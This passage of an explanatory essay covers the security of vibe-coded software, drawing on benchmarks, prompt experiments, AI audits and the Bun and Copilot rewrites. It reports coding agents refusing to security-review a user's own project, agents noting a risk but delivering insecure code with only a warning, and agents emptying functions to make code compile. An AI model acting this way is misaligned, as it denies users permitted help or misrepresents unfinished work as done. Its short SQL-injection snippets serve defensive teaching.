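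But an agent signs when it makes the commit itself, whereas a programmer who takes a suggestion, rewrites half of it and commits it by hand usually leaves no signature. Signed code might therefore have had less human attention than AI-assisted code in general. The vendors' figures would then overstate the problems with AI-assisted programming, but perhaps be closer to what a vibe coder should expect.

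Review has a similar effect on the studies of bugs. A maintainer has usually had the chance to reject a pull request before it is merged, so those studies measure the agent and the reviewer together.

The manager wasn't going to write the site by hand either. The realistic alternatives were to hire a programmer, pay for an existing booking service or keep using the telephone. None of these studies fairly compared an agent with a hired programmer, which would require giving both the same one-sentence request and having the same people audit both websites without knowing which was which.

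## Do newer models, better instructions or automatic checks solve the problem?

Optimists expect vibe-coded software to become safe without anyone having to read the code. Models are improving quickly and can often find the vulnerabilities they write.

There is good evidence of improvement. When Endor Labs started its league table in March 2026, Codex with GPT-5.4 led with working and secure solutions for 17.3% of the SusVibes tasks, according to its report *Is AI coding safe?*. By September the best score was 37.4%. Some of that rise isn't progress, because by June Endor Labs listed the same harness and model at 21.8%, but 37.4% is still about 70% higher.

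Models recalling known fixes can't explain all of the rise either. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same harness. The share of solutions that worked rose from 67.6% to 82.1%, and the share that were also secure rose from 20.1% to 34.1%. The checking system flagged 16 of Astra's solutions as possible copies of the known fix, but a language model reviewed and cleared all 16.

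Models have also become good at finding flaws. Willison (2026) noted in April that the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos at this. Unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was available to everyone. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter in the newsletter of the course provider deeplearning.ai, recommends asking a coding agent to scan a whole program for security problems, since even a basic prompt "can go a long way".

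The clinic manager could type such a prompt without knowing any programming. But according to the letter, Claude Code with Fable 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to review the writer's own project. They presumably refused because a request to find weaknesses looks much the same whether it comes from an owner or an attacker.

### Veracode's repeated test

Veracode, which sells software security tools, has been giving models the same 80 small coding tasks since 2025. Its *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the design. Each task is a single function with some code missing and a comment describing what that code should do. Veracode wrote five tasks for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw. The model writes the missing code, and Veracode's static analysis tool checks the result for the kind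 of flaw that the task targets.

A model can fill each gap safely or unsafely. One task asks for a user's record from a database. On the clinics' site, the same choice could look like this:

```python
# Unsafe: the visitor's text becomes part of the command
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE id = {number}")

# Safe: the database treats the visitor's text only as a value
db.execute("SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE id = ?", (number,))
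```

Both versions find appointment 512 when someone asks for it. In the unsafe version, if a visitor sends `512 OR 1=1` instead of a number, the query matches every appointment, because 1 always equals 1.

The prompts don't mention security, and the models work without tools or a second attempt. In the first round, more than 100 models chose the safe version in an average of 55% of the tasks. The average was 55% again in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), published in July. Nearly all of the code now compiles, so the models have become better at writing valid code but not at choosing the safe version.

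GPT-5.5 did best in summer 2026, at 68%. GPT-5 Mini had scored 72% in October 2025, but with 80 tasks the difference is only about three answers, too few to show a decline. Models that reason at length before answering averaged 56%, and the others 51%. Specialised coding models did no better than general ones, and model size made almost no difference.

The average conceals a large difference between the four flaws. The summer figures come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

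| Flaw | Safe in spring 2026 | Safe in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser) | 15% | 15% |
| Log injection (a visitor's text forges entries in the program's records) | 13% | 12% |

The tasks are split evenly among the four flaws, so a model that always avoided the first two and never the last two would score 50%. Six of the eleven models in the summer round scored between 50% and 53%. The flat average therefore seems to combine two problems that models have mostly solved with two that they have barely started on. (The four rates average about 49%, so they probably cover a different selection of models from the 56%.)

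To prevent cross-site scripting, a program has to escape a visitor's text before displaying it. Veracode points out that a model may be unable to tell which values came from a visitor. A variable called `name` could hold text a patient typed or a fixed label, and another part of the program might already have escaped it. The test therefore partly measures what models do without that information. A careful programmer would escape the text anyway, but in Jost and colleagues' trial, 79% of the working programs written without AI had a cross-site scripting flaw.

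The best evidence on models released after Veracode's summer round comes from SusVibes. Haynes calculates that 29.7% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions were secure, compared with 41.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 42.9% for Fable 5.1. Because the newest models from two companies scored so close together, he suspects that the limit is "a property of the problem" more than a weakness of one model. But Astra gained 12 percentage points on its predecessor, so the limit doesn't look fixed.

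Absolute scores also depend heavily on the tasks. GPT-5.5 was safe on 68% of Veracode's tasks, but only about 28% of its working SusVibes solutions in Cursor were secure. The SusVibes agents had a standing instruction to follow security practices and could open other files to see where a value came from, but they had to write much more code. Only the trend within each test is informative, and the two trends conflict.

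### Training a model to look for hidden risks

To see what secure agents do differently, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 35B, in the same harness on SusVibes and read the records of tasks that both had solved. Qwen's solutions were less secure, and it was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan for the relevant risk or test for it.

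GPT-5.6 Sol's own secure solutions also involved more of this work than its insecure ones. Passing the security tests correlated at 0.285 with planning for the risk, 0.199 with testing for it and 0.469 with writing a protection against it. The last correlation is almost bound to be high, because code with the right protection should pass the tests.

The researchers then trained Qwen on four tasks:

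- building a feature from an ordinary request
- building one after being told the type of flaw to avoid
- working out the unstated security requirements from a request
- writing tests that tell a vulnerable version from a secure one

The model then received further training, either through rewards for passing tests or by learning from a copy of itself that had security hints. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of weakness that were not in the training data, the version that learned from the copy with hints solved 15 securely, up from 6, and produced 30 working solutions, up from 16.

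Training on security didn't make the model worse at ordinary programming, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by up to 4.1 points. This supports the optimistic view by suggesting that low security scores partly reflect what developers train models to do. But half of the trained model's working solutions on the 78 tasks were still vulnerable. Training only on examples of secure solutions helped when the model built whole back ends, but lowered the share of secure solutions when it added features to existing projects.

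### Changing the prompt

The clinic manager can't train a model but can change the request. Deng and colleagues measured how much this helps by rerunning the steps where agents had introduced flaws into applications the team had audited. They chose 70 of the flaws they could recreate, covering all eight of their failure modes except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce.

For each flaw, they restored the project to its state just before the mistake, asked an agent for the same feature without mentioning the risk, and checked by hand whether the same flaw or a similar one came back. The baseline used a short, non-expert prompt, an ordinary harness and GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-strength model. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. All eight ran three times on every flaw, for 210 runs each and 1,680 in total.

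| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness includes a security skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
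| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

The security skill is a freely available set of instructions by Addy Osmani that the agent can load when needed. Adding a few words about production to the prompt worked about as well. Deng and colleagues think the phrase leads the agent to treat robustness as part of a finished task.

The flaw did not appear in about three quarters of the baseline runs, although it had occurred every time in the original projects. The newer model could be one reason, and chance could be another, because the researchers picked moments when something had gone wrong, and some of those mistakes would not have happened on a second try.

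Halving the rate still leaves a considerable risk for a whole application. Suppose the clinics' site needs six features as risky as these, and each goes wrong independently. The chance of at least one flaw is 83% at a rate of 25.7% per feature, and 50% at 11.0%. Each configuration changed only one thing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a production-ready prompt and a security skill would do better together.

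Moving from Luna to Terra, a stronger model, cut the rate by about a third, but Sol, the strongest of the three, did no better than Terra. GPT-6 Astra later did much better than Sol on SusVibes, so progress had not ended.

The detailed technical prompt did worst. According to Deng and colleagues, it made agents follow the specification more literally and left less room for their own judgement about security. Andročec's list of security requirements, however, roughly halved the number of flaws. This may be because the list stated what the finished application must guarantee, while the technical prompt described how to build it. For example, if the manager has read that websites keep logins in the browser's local storage and tells the agent to do the same, the agent may obey without considering a safer method.

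The effect also depended on how the original flaw had arisen. Most of the audited flaws came from hidden security rules, meaning requirements that were never stated. Asking for production-ready code worked best on this group, reducing the share of runs in which the flaws returned from 24.2% to 6.1%. With the security skill, flaws from protections that covered only part of the code fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but flaws from unfinished temporary code stayed at 28.6%. Flaws from quick fixes to errors returned most often at baseline, in 48.1% of runs, and in 25.9% with either remedy. Each group had only 21 to 66 runs per configuration, so the exact rates are uncertain.

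Results also varied between identical runs. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, the three attempts did not all have the same result. An agent that writes a safe page today may therefore write an unsafe one tomorrow in response to the same request.

### Agents that notice the risk and leave it in

The flaw returned in 434 of the 1,680 runs. In 90 of these, about one in five, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code. Deng and colleagues found that agents often added a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the problem.

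On the clinics' site, this might be a line at the end of a long message advising the manager to add access rules before launch. An experienced programmer would treat that line as unfinished work, but the manager sees a working page, may not know what an access rule is, and has no reason to think the agent could have written the rules straight away.

These 90 cases are also the easiest to prevent, because the agent has already done the difficult part by acknowledging the risk. Deng and colleagues suggest that an unresolved risk should block the agent from finishing. Such a rule would not help in the other 344 runs, where the agent did not acknowledge the risk.

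### When security hints break the feature

Zhao and colleagues found that instructions helped less on SusVibes. They ran SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet in three ways. The standard run included a general reminder about security. In another, the agent first picked the likely weaknesses from a list, then wrote the code with those in mind. In the third, the prompt identified the exact weakness.

| Instruction | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
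|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt identifies the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Hints about security weaknesses made working solutions somewhat safer but also caused some features to fail. When the agent chose which weaknesses to consider, it gained five secure solutions but lost 13 working ones. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it focused on security and neglected other requirements.

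It was also poor at predicting which weaknesses were relevant to a task. It picked about seven kinds per task, when usually only one was relevant. Even among secure solutions, its choices covered only about two thirds of the relevant weaknesses.

For someone who can't read code, losing some working features in exchange for better security might be reasonable, because a broken booking page is easier to notice than an insecure one. However, a quick repair could remove the protection again.

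Several differences between the studies could explain why instructions helped so much more in Deng's re-runs. The SusVibes agents already had a security reminder, so that experiment measured what a second one added. They also used an older model and worked in much larger programs. Finally, Deng and colleagues checked only whether the flaw came back, so a broken but harmless feature would count as a success in their study but as a failure on SusVibes.

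### What static analysis can see

Automatic checks don't depend on the agent thinking of a risk while it writes code, and they cost far less than human review. Haynes estimates that reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working SusVibes solutions would take 78 hours and cost $7,800, compared with $672 for running the model on all the tasks.

Static analysis is the oldest of these checks. To find injection flaws, a tool uses a list of places where outside text enters a program, places where that text can do damage, and functions that make it harmless. It traces the text through the code and raises an alarm if the text can reach a dangerous place without passing through one of those functions. Simpler rules search for outdated encryption functions or text that looks like a secret key.

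Such a tool would flag the unsafe query from Veracode's example and accept the safe one. But the safe query still lets any patient read a stranger's appointment by changing the number. A version that prevents this also checks whose appointment it is:

```python
db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE id = ? AND patient_id = ?",
    (number, current_patient),
)
```

A static analysis tool cannot determine that this version is better, because nothing in the code indicates that appointments are private. For a public list of opening hours, the shorter query would be correct. Veracode left file path flaws out of its test for a similar reason. Detecting them would require information about which files the program is supposed to open.

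Static analysis tools can also raise false alarms. Veracode's tool ignores the order in which statements run and the conditions that control them, so it could warn about a value that the program has already checked. The company chose four flaws that the tool can assess accurately despite this limitation.

There is little evidence about how well safeguards work in vibe coding. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* classifies 272 reports of safeguards in the literature. Of these, 149 only recommend a safeguard, 85 describe one in use and 38 test one, with mixed results. In one test, a static analysis tool missed a flaw in code that calls itself repeatedly. In another, relying on a single scanner gave a misleading picture of the software's security.

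### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can read code more like a human reviewer does and may infer that a table called `appointments` should be private. The audit by Deng and colleagues, in which AI agents did most of the searching, shows how well this can work.

The researchers audited each of the 200 applications four times, using two agents with two sets of security instructions each. The agents were GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. One set of instructions came from OpenAI, and the other included conventional static analysis tools.

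| Stage | Reports left | Average per application |
|---|---|---|
| Four AI audits | 11,150 | 56 |
| Merging duplicates and removing flaws that people had introduced | 2,125 | 11 |
| Automatic probing | 1,287 | 6.4 |
| Review by two people | 1,186 | 5.9 |

In the probing stage, another agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach the faulty code and looked for protections along the way. It then tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. This removed 838 candidates. The human reviewers removed only 101 more, so about 92% of the candidates left after probing were real flaws.

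Without the probing, 44% of the candidates would have been wrong or unconfirmed. A manager who told an agent to fix everything on that list would get many changes to correct code, each of which could break something.

The researchers also ran the audit on Juice Shop, an online shop deliberately built with vulnerabilities for security training, and it found 95.7% of the known flaws. Juice Shop is public and much discussed, so the models may have learned about its flaws in training, although some became public after that training ended. The audit would probably find a smaller share of the flaws in an application that nobody has written about.

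Asking an agent to review its own changes made almost no difference in the re-runs, while dedicated audits found about six real flaws in each application. These findings are compatible because the self-check prompt asked for a general review from an agent that had just written the code, whereas the auditors started afresh with detailed security instructions.

The auditors also did much more work. The 200 audits took 128 hours of computing time and 2.85 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or about 39 minutes and 14 million tokens per application. The researchers only looked for flaws, so the audit does not show how often an agent would repair them correctly.

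### Scans before an application goes public

Some vibe coding platforms now run checks themselves. In June 2026, Lovable introduced an automatic scan before publication, according to Fla's *Lovable adds automatic security scanning before publishing*. Lovable says in its announcement that the scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and looks for common problems such as missing row-level security and gaps in permissions. It can repair some of them if the repair won't affect how the application works. Administrators can choose to block publication when the scan finds critical problems.

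A scan like this works well for the worst version of the clinics' problem, an `appointments` table with no rules at all. It could also recognise the open rule `USING (true)`. But a rule that lets all logged-in staff read all appointments would look reasonable, and only the clinics know whether it is. If blocking is optional, the manager also has to decide what to do about a critical warning, and may think the site is finished and see the warning only as an obstacle to Friday's demonstration.

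Lovable also offers a more thorough deep scan, but according to Lovable's *Security view*, it doesn't run automatically while people work. Its results apply to one version of the code, and Lovable marks them as old after a change. The manager would therefore have to know about the deep scan, run it, and run it again after adding the waiting list.

Replit's *Security scanner* describes a similar arrangement. Replit checks the files its agent changes for common insecure patterns, and the agent prepares repairs. A person then inspects the repairs, applies them and republishes the application. If that person applies a repair but doesn't republish, the vulnerable version stays online.

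It is too early to tell how much Lovable's scan has helped. Crissy Field's count of Lovable sites that exposed email addresses covers projects from December 2025 to September 2026, so it includes projects published both before and after the scan began.

### Checking the files as well as the code

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, about 512,000 lines, in a publicly downloadable package. The cause was a packaging mistake, not an error in the program's code. The package included a source map, a file that helps programmers trace faults in compressed code back to the original. This one contained the complete original code, and nobody had excluded it from the package.

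*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) calls the program largely vibe-coded, based on its lead developer's statement that Claude Code had written all of his contributions. People may still have read that code. But the mistake could easily happen in vibe coding, where people ask for files to be created and seldom ask for files to be left out. The user in Deng's audit who published a database backup on GitHub made a similar mistake.

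VibeGuard inspects a project just before publication and blocks its release if it finds too much wrong. It looks for source maps, private keys and settings files, missing exclusion lists, passwords in the code, and loosely specified outside libraries. Xie tested it on eight small projects, seven with planted flaws and one without. VibeGuard found all 17 expected problems, raised two false alarms and correctly decided whether to block each project.

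That is a weak test, because Xie designed both the tool and the flaws. Xie describes the perfect detection rate as an upper bound until someone tries the tool on real projects. It also works only with JavaScript and Python packages, and it can't find flaws that appear only when a program runs. But the approach is useful for people who don't read code. Xie writes that in vibe coding, security enforcement that depends on human review "is not enforcement at all", and the tool can stop a publication without anyone understanding the reason.

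### Which remedy suits which omission

Different remedies work on different omissions. This table shows the percentage of Deng's re-runs in which each type of flaw still returned with the better of the two most effective remedies, the production-ready prompt and the security skill.

| What the software lacks | On the booking site | What helps most | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known safe method | A safe database query | Newer models and static analysis | Models still rarely escape text without a reminder |
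| An unstated security rule | A login check on the spreadsheet download | Asking for production-ready code, then an AI audit | 6% |
| A protection that covers all the code | The same check on the oldest pages | A security skill, then an AI audit | 3% |
| The end of a temporary solution | A real login in place of `demo123` | Asking for production-ready code | 14% |
| A protection that someone removed to fix an error | Access rules on the staff schedule | Either the prompt or the skill | 26% |
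| An exclusion | A backup kept out of the published files | A check just before publication | Evidence from real projects |
| A rule that only the clinics know | Receptionists see only their own clinic's patients | Stating the rule and enforcing it in the database | Someone has to state it |
| Sensible behaviour in an edge case | Two patients press "Book" together | Stating the rule, then a database constraint or a property-based test | Someone has to think of the case |
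| A suitable architecture | Separate notes for each clinic | Deciding before real data arrives | Later checks can't restore lost information |

Better models and tools help most where the right answer is the same for nearly every application. No clinic wants passwords stored in readable form, so a model can learn that rule and a tool can check it. Omissions of this kind are also the most likely to keep getting rarer as models improve.

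Newer models can also help with the clinics' own rules, for instance by prompting the user to decide whether receptionists at different clinics may see one another's patients. But a model can't work out the answer from the code, because the same site would be correct if the clinics were branches of one practice and a serious breach if they were competitors. An automatic check can't tell whether the site is correct either, until somebody records the answer in a form it can test.

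## When is it reasonable to use code that nobody has read?

A lot of software doesn't involve a question like the one about the receptionists. Suppose the clinic manager has 400 scanned letters with names like `scan0017.pdf` and wants a script to rename each one by its date. If the script works on a copy of the folder, the worst likely result is a set of badly named copies that the manager can delete, so paying somebody to read the code would cost more than the mistake.

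Karpathy recommended vibe coding only for throwaway projects, and even people who warn against it for other software tend to accept it for these. In *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) wants companies to write detailed specifications and check generated code against them. But Alenezi also calls vibe coding "legitimate and valuable" for trying out ideas, prototyping and learning, and concedes that writing a specification for a simple project takes more effort than it saves.

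A prototype can also reveal requirements that nobody has stated. If the manager shows the other clinics a booking site full of made-up patients, somebody will probably ask, "Can your receptionists see our patients?" People are much more likely to think of that when they are looking at a screen.

### The case for not reading large programs

Defenders of unread code also say that critics compare it with the wrong alternative. A manager who wants files renamed would not hire a programmer, so the choice is between an unread script and renaming them by hand.

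Some large projects face the same choice. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in 11 days. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year, with no time for other improvements. "We never would've done that," he writes. Stephen Toub led a similar rewrite of the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent, and he writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that it "wasn't affordable before agents".

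Reading all of the new code would have removed most of the saving in labour. Sumner's agents wrote up to about 1,300 lines a minute, and the Rust version has about 780,000 lines. Someone who carefully reads a thousand lines a day would need about three working years to read it all, roughly as long as Sumner expected it would take to write the program by hand.

GitHub describes the same pressure across its whole site, where more than one in five code reviews now involve an agent. It says, "Throughput has scaled exponentially. Human review capacity hasn't," but it advises reviewing more deliberately rather than stopping.

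This argument is much weaker for a typical vibe-coded application. At the same pace, a programmer could read the median application in the audit by Deng and colleagues in eight or nine days, which the clinics could pay for.

The defenders have a better point when they say that reading is an unreliable check anyway. Human programmers let every flaw in SusVibes into a real project. Before the port, Bun's team relied on careful review to make sure that the program released each piece of memory exactly once, but crashes and leaks kept coming. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, rejects many such mistakes, although about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer takes over part of the responsibility. The port therefore replaced some reading with a rule that a machine enforces, as a row-level security rule would on the clinics' site.

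### What stood in for reading at Bun

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each common pattern in the Zig code into Rust. Claude wrote the answers into a guide, which Sumner read. The agents then tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

One agent translated each file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. When all the files had been translated, the agents fixed the errors the compiler reported, about 16,000 at one stage, and then ran Bun's test suite until everything passed.

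The test suite did most of the checking that a reader would otherwise do. On Linux it has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million separate checks. People had built it up for the Zig version, but the tests are in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. Sumner reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and he checked that the tests were actually running before he accepted the new code.

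He also read much of the Rust code alongside the Zig and watched what the reviewing agents caught. At one point the agents, told to get every part to compile, emptied the functions that wouldn't. Sumner then had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a blog post in favour of the rewrite, praises him for describing a procedure instead of pretending that a single prompt is enough. That's fair, but it also means Bun is not an example of vibe coding in Karpathy's sense. Sumner left many lines unread but knew the old program well enough to recognise a bad translation.

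The release came in stages too. Sumner merged the code into the main project on 14 May 2026, but the stable version still ran on Zig. From 17 June, Anthropic shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the program. People who updated Claude Code therefore tested the port, whether they knew it or not. The stable release followed on 20 August, according to Bun (2026).

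Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that did the work, so Sumner has an incentive to tell the story favorably. But outsiders can check much of it, and some have moved their products to the new version. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reports that Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies, now uses the new version for everything in its Bun containers.

### What went wrong afterwards

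By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all since fixed. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs that he could reproduce in the old one.

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line performed a step inside a check that the step had succeeded. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` runs it only in the version that developers use for testing. The version that users get therefore skipped the step, which caused a fault in a tool that refreshes web pages during development. The fault never appeared in the developers' version, and a person comparing the two lines could easily have missed it.

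Reading the code would probably have caught another bug. In Bun's list of file names, an agent had set a size to 64 where the Zig code calculated 2,048, with a comment that this was a placeholder until a later phase. It was never replaced, so the limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. Deng and colleagues found the same kind of forgotten placeholder in vibe-coded applications, and this one got past two AI reviewers and more than a million checks.

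A port also copies old faults. The smaller list exposed a counting error that was already in the Zig code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) says that code quality was already Bun's main problem before the rewrite. He created Zig, the language Bun had just left, so he is hardly neutral, but his complaint points to a real limit of tests written for the old program. They can show that the new program behaves the same way, but not that the behaviour or structure was good.

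The agents wrote the code in 11 days, but users waited another 14 weeks for the stable version, partly because the team kept adding features. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a disappointed user, lists the release dates that Sumner announced and missed. He also counted more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision, and 15,800 commits in a month from Bun's automated account against 790 from Sumner. He doesn't show that this made the program worse, but the counts suggest that Bun's people now read a much smaller share of the changes than they did of the port.

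### The Copilot rewrite

GitHub's agents replaced, piece by piece, the Copilot runtime, which runs the agent's sessions, tools and calls to AI models. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about 14.5 weeks and roughly $120,000 of AI use. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work went through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. New Rust parts could work with the remaining TypeScript, so the team could try each piece inside a working program.

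GitHub advertised this as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built some of the connecting code. Still, no human read all 800,000 lines. If the pull requests carried all of the new code, they averaged about 6,250 lines each, or six days of careful reading, and nearly nine arrived every week, so the reviewers must have been selective. GitHub also made the fastest way of running the new version optional at first, which limited the number of people a mistake could affect.

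### What the clinics don't have

Both projects began with a program that already did the right thing most of the time. Babushka (2026), in *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business*, calls working code "a ledger of bugs someone already fixed", because every odd-looking condition may have been added after an incident. *What's in a codebase?* similarly calls the existing code "the most faithful spec of the product". Nobody at Bun had to write down what the program should do, because the old version and its tests already showed the right behaviour in thousands of cases.

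A working original also makes it possible to check whether the tests are reliable. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and compares the results. It then adds mistakes to the new program to see whether the tests detect them.

The clinics' site has no original to compare it with. The nearest thing is the receptionists' appointment book, and running both for a month would be a good way to find double bookings and lost appointments. But that comparison wouldn't reveal whether a stranger can read the site's database. The rules about who may see what are in people's heads or in contracts between the clinics.

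Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, describes old systems whose code no longer fully shows what the program must do, so engineers have to discover the hidden constraints before changing anything. He mentions the view that a project has this problem as soon as an agent writes code that nobody decided on step by step. On that view, the clinics' site would have the problem from its first day, without the years of use that usually make up for it in an old system.

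### Five conditions

Whether it is reasonable to use code that nobody has read depends first on who can reach the program and whose data it holds, because these determine who could get hurt. It also depends on whether the damage can be undone. A clinic can fix a double booking, but it can't undo the leak of a patient's diagnosis. The longer a program must last, the more trouble a poor architecture will cause.

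The last condition is an independent check, one that doesn't come from the request the agent was working on. This rules out the agent's own tests. Bun's tests qualify because people wrote them earlier, for a different version.

| | Personal script | Internal dashboard | The clinics' site | Port with a full test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it? | Its owner | Staff, if the login works | Anyone | Everyone who uses the program |
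| Whose data? | The owner's | The company's, perhaps customers' | Patients' | Often other people's |
| Can damage be undone? | Yes, with a copy | Mostly, if it only displays data | Not after a leak | Faults yes, leaks no |
| How long must it last? | A day | Months | Years | Years |
| Independent check? | The owner sees the result | Compare it with the original figures | None | The old tests and the old program |
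| Is unread code reasonable? | Yes | Only if someone has tested the login from outside | No | Yes, for what the tests cover, with a staged release |

These answers can't be totalled into a score. The port looks nearly as bad as the clinics' site in the first four rows, and the check makes the difference. But the check covers only behaviour that somebody has tested, which is one reason Sumner followed the port with 11 rounds of AI security review.

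Labels such as "personal" and "internal" can also mislead. A personal script that logs in to the clinics' patient records can access patients' data, no matter how few people run it. A dashboard is internal only if outsiders can't open it, and Red Access found thousands of company tools on the open web that contained sensitive data.

### Prototypes that become products

Critics reply that prototypes often end up being used as products, because a working prototype is already most of the way there and few people want to pay to have it built again.

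Bun is an example. Days before the merge, people on the forum Hacker News were arguing about Sumner's branch. In a comment that another user, legerdemain, later quoted, he told them, "There's a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely." He seems to have meant it, as he says he expected the attempt to fail and changed his mind when most of the tests started to pass. The manager would have no such tests, only a site that looked finished.

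The demonstration-grade designs that Deng and colleagues found in live applications are less encouraging examples. The audit doesn't show how often prototypes end up in use, because it included only applications that were already public.

Defenders can answer that agents have also made it easier to throw a prototype away and start again. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, lists Shopify, X and Discord among the companies now rewriting large programs, and says AI has changed the economics. This is convincing for a week-old prototype, which has few bug fixes to lose. But somebody has to do the rewrite, and the easiest time is before the first real patient books. Until then, the manager can run the prototype on only one laptop and fill it with invented patients, so that the other managers can't start using it right after Friday's demonstration.

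## What skills does a person need to check generated code?

Somebody should check the clinics' site before the first real patient books. The flaws that auditors find in vibe-coded applications cluster in a few places, so the checker doesn't need to read every line with equal attention. The seven checks below focus on those places.

| Check | What one does | Possible without reading code? |
|---|---|---|
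| Routes | List every way into the program and who may use it | Partly |
| Outside input | Follow what visitors send to where the program stores, displays or runs it | Partly |
| Two accounts | Log in as one person and try to open another person's data | Yes |
| Schema and access rules | Read what the database holds and who may read or change it | Partly |
| Leftovers | Search for secrets, to-do notes and code marked as temporary | Partly |
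| Standing rules | Write down what must always be true and try the boundaries | Yes |
| Dependencies | Draw which part of the program uses which | No |

A useful list of routes gives each route's address, who should be able to use it and who actually can. The manager can fill in who should have access, but finding out who does have it means reading the code. In Flask, a Python framework for websites, a reviewer would search for lines that begin with `@app.get` or `@app.post`. File uploads and messages from other companies' services are also entry points, and in an application built with Lovable, the database is one too. An agent can draft the list, but the reviewer should compare it with the search results, since a route that the agent left unprotected may also be missing from its list.

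Outside input includes web addresses, uploaded file names and anything else a visitor controls. The reviewer follows each value through the code to the database query, page, file name or command that uses it, and checks for the protection needed there. Someone who can't program can do a rough version of this check by typing `<b>test</b>` into every text box. If "test" later appears in bold, the site isn't escaping visitors' text.

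For the two-account test, the manager creates two made-up patients, Anna and Ben, and logs in as each in a separate browser. The manager then copies the address of Anna's booking and opens it as Ben, then again without logging in. Many pages fetch their data in the background from an address that doesn't appear in the address bar. The browser's developer tools list these requests under "Network", and a beginner with some patience can learn to find them.

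A database's schema is its list of tables, columns and constraints. For each table with personal data, the reviewer looks for the column that records whose row it is, because without it an access rule has nothing to compare with the current user's ID. Reading each rule aloud as a sentence helps. `USING (true)` becomes "allow this always", which even someone without training would question, but longer conditions take some training to understand.

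Searching for leftover temporary code and secrets takes minutes. A search for `for now`, `for demo` and `bypass` would have found three of the flaws that Deng and colleagues describe, including the login that ignored passwords. Other useful search terms are `TODO`, `placeholder`, `secret` and `password`. Judging the results is harder. For example, Supabase's anon key is harmless in public, but a key to OpenAI's paid services is not. If a real secret has been published, the owner has to replace it, because Git keeps the old version even after the secret is deleted from the current files.

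The manager is the best person to write the standing rules, such as "no patient can see another patient's appointments". Agents sometimes ask about requirements, but not always about these. In Forrester's *Secure Vibe Coding*, an analyst describes how Cursor responded to a request for a weather application by asking whether to use Fahrenheit, show the humidity and include a blue button. Once a rule is written down, the manager can try values on either side of any limit it sets, and a programmer can turn it into a database constraint or a property-based test.

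A dependency diagram has a box for each part of the program and an arrow wherever one part uses another. It shows which pages a change could break and whether any part reaches the data without going through the code that checks permissions.

### Checking one route

Suppose the manager asked for a page where patients can see their upcoming appointments, and the agent wrote this route:

```python
@app.get("/api/appointments")
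def list_appointments():
    # TODO: take the patient from the login once accounts work
    patient_id = request.args["patient_id"]
    rows = db.execute(
        f"SELECT * FROM appointments WHERE patient_id = {patient_id}"
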